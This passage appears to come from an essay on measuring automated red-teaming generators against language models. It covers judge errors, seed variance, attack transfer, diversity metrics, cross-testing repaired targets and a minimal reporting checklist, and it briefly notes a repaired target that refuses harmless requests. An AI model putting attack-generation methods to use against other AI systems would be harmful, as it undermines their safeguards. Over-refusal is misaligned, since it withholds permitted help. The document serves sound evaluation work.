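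An average over goals can hide the one that matters most. If the generator succeeds 1% of the time on nine goals and 80% of the time on a tenth, its average is 8.9%. The worst-case figure is more useful to a developer worried about the tenth goal. But the maximum of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the tester should measure that goal again with new test cases.

The goals also determine how much a success means. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests that a study had used to test OpenAI's ban on political activities. Complying with one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. The failure rate also depends on how difficult the tests are. OpenAI built one set of tests in its GPT-5.5 system card around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

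Using the same judge doesn't make two targets' failure rates comparable if the judge makes different mistakes on each target. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two targets both fail half the time and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the judge could record a failure rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other. This happens if it catches 90% of the first target's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its good answers, but catches 76% of the second target's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its good answers. The same problem affects comparisons between generators, because some attacks produce more of the confused answers that judges misclassify as harmful.

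The random seed can determine whether a trained generator always succeeds or always fails. Yun and colleagues trained a generator with PPO and a novelty reward three times against Gemma 3 4B. The target resisted 33.3% of the generator's test cases on average, with a standard deviation of 47.1 points, which is almost exactly what would result if two runs always succeeded and one never did. Their headline result of 31% against a repaired target also has a standard deviation of 25.5 points.

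A generator usually does best against the target it trained on. Its results on that target show what an attacker could achieve by concentrating on that model, while its results on other models show how well existing attacks carry over. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted earlier hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but that the success rate rose sharply once testers developed attacks for the new model.

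### Better measures of variety

Self-BLEU depends on settings that differ between studies. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) compares single words, while *TriPlay-RL* (2026) combines runs of words of several lengths. "What is your favourite song?" and "What is your favourite film?" share four of their five words but only one of their two four-word runs, so the pair looks much more varied when four-word runs are compared. Adding test cases also tends to raise Self-BLEU, even when the generator hasn't changed, because the standard version counts a run as shared if any other test case contains it.

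Embedding distance can reward a generator more for changing the story around a request than for changing the request itself. Suppose an embedding has a part for the request, with length 0.6, and a perpendicular part for the story, with length 0.8. The same request in two unrelated stories has a cosine similarity of $0.6^2+0.8^2\times0=0.36$, so the distance is 0.64. Two unrelated requests in the same story have a distance of only 0.36. By this measure, a generator that puts one request into a hundred unrelated stories is more varied than one that finds a hundred different faults using a single story.

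Yun and colleagues instead compare Llama Guard's harm categories, so two test cases have a distance of 0 if they share a category and 1 if they don't. A generator whose test cases all concern privacy scores 0, however varied their wording, while one whose test cases are spread evenly over six categories scores about 0.83. This score is easy to interpret but coarse, since one category can contain many unrelated faults. It is also distorted by the judge's mistakes. Yun and colleagues report that their generator covered six of 11 categories, but their example for specialised advice is a question about treating tetanus, which the target answered sensibly.

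Counting distinct failures is better if the tester first removes false alarms and uses a fixed number of test cases. Kwon and colleagues took 1,024 test cases from each method and grouped the successful ones. Grouping by embedding still has the problem with stories, so a person or a language model should check whether the groups represent different faults.

Cross-testing avoids having to define similarity. The tester repairs one copy of the target using generator A's test cases and another copy using generator B's, then runs each generator against the copy repaired with the other generator's cases. If A wrote only question C from the earlier toy example and B wrote both C and D, B would still find a failure with D in the copy repaired with A's cases, but A would find none in the copy repaired with B's.

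Yun and colleagues ran this test with their scheme, Active Attacks, which restarts the generator against a repaired target. The table shows their results averaged over four targets.

| Generator | Failure rate, unrepaired target (%) | Its failure rate after repair with Active Attacks' cases (%) | Active Attacks' failure rate after repair with its cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 92.2 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
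| PPO with novelty reward | 81.5 | 0.7 | 48.5 |
| Flow network and refitting | 96.6 | 0.2 | 28.1 |
| Active Attacks | 88.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The flow network and the plain policy gradient both have higher failure rates than Active Attacks. But repairs based on test cases from those two methods left many of the attacks from Active Attacks working, while repairs based on test cases from Active Attacks stopped nearly all of the other two methods' attacks. The last two columns are therefore more useful than the first to a developer who wants to fix the target.

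A target that learns to refuse everything would block every generator in cross-testing. The tester therefore also needs to measure how often each repaired copy refuses harmless requests, especially ones that resemble the test cases.

### A minimal report

Kaur proposes a template with more than 20 entries for results in which nothing failed, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend stating exactly what a test is meant to measure before running it. To compare two generators, a shorter list would cover most of the problems above:

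- the exact version and settings of the target, and whether each generator trained on it
- the goals, and what counts as a failure for each
- the number of queries to the target, during training and for each final test case
- the success rate on the first attempt and after several larger numbers of attempts, next to the rate for repeating the plain request equally often
- counts of successes and attempts for every goal, with the worst goal as well as the average
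- the judge's false alarms and misses on a human-labelled sample from each generator
- results for every training run, including failed ones
- the number of distinct confirmed failures in a fixed number of test cases, and a cross-test if the tester can retrain the target

Both generators should have the same target, goals, judge and query limit. Most of this requires only record-keeping, but Kaur found that only one result across nine public reports on frontier models included the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

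Detecting small differences also takes large samples. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 independent test cases for each rate to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 0.5% from one of 1%. Variation between training runs adds uncertainty that more test cases from the same run don't reduce.
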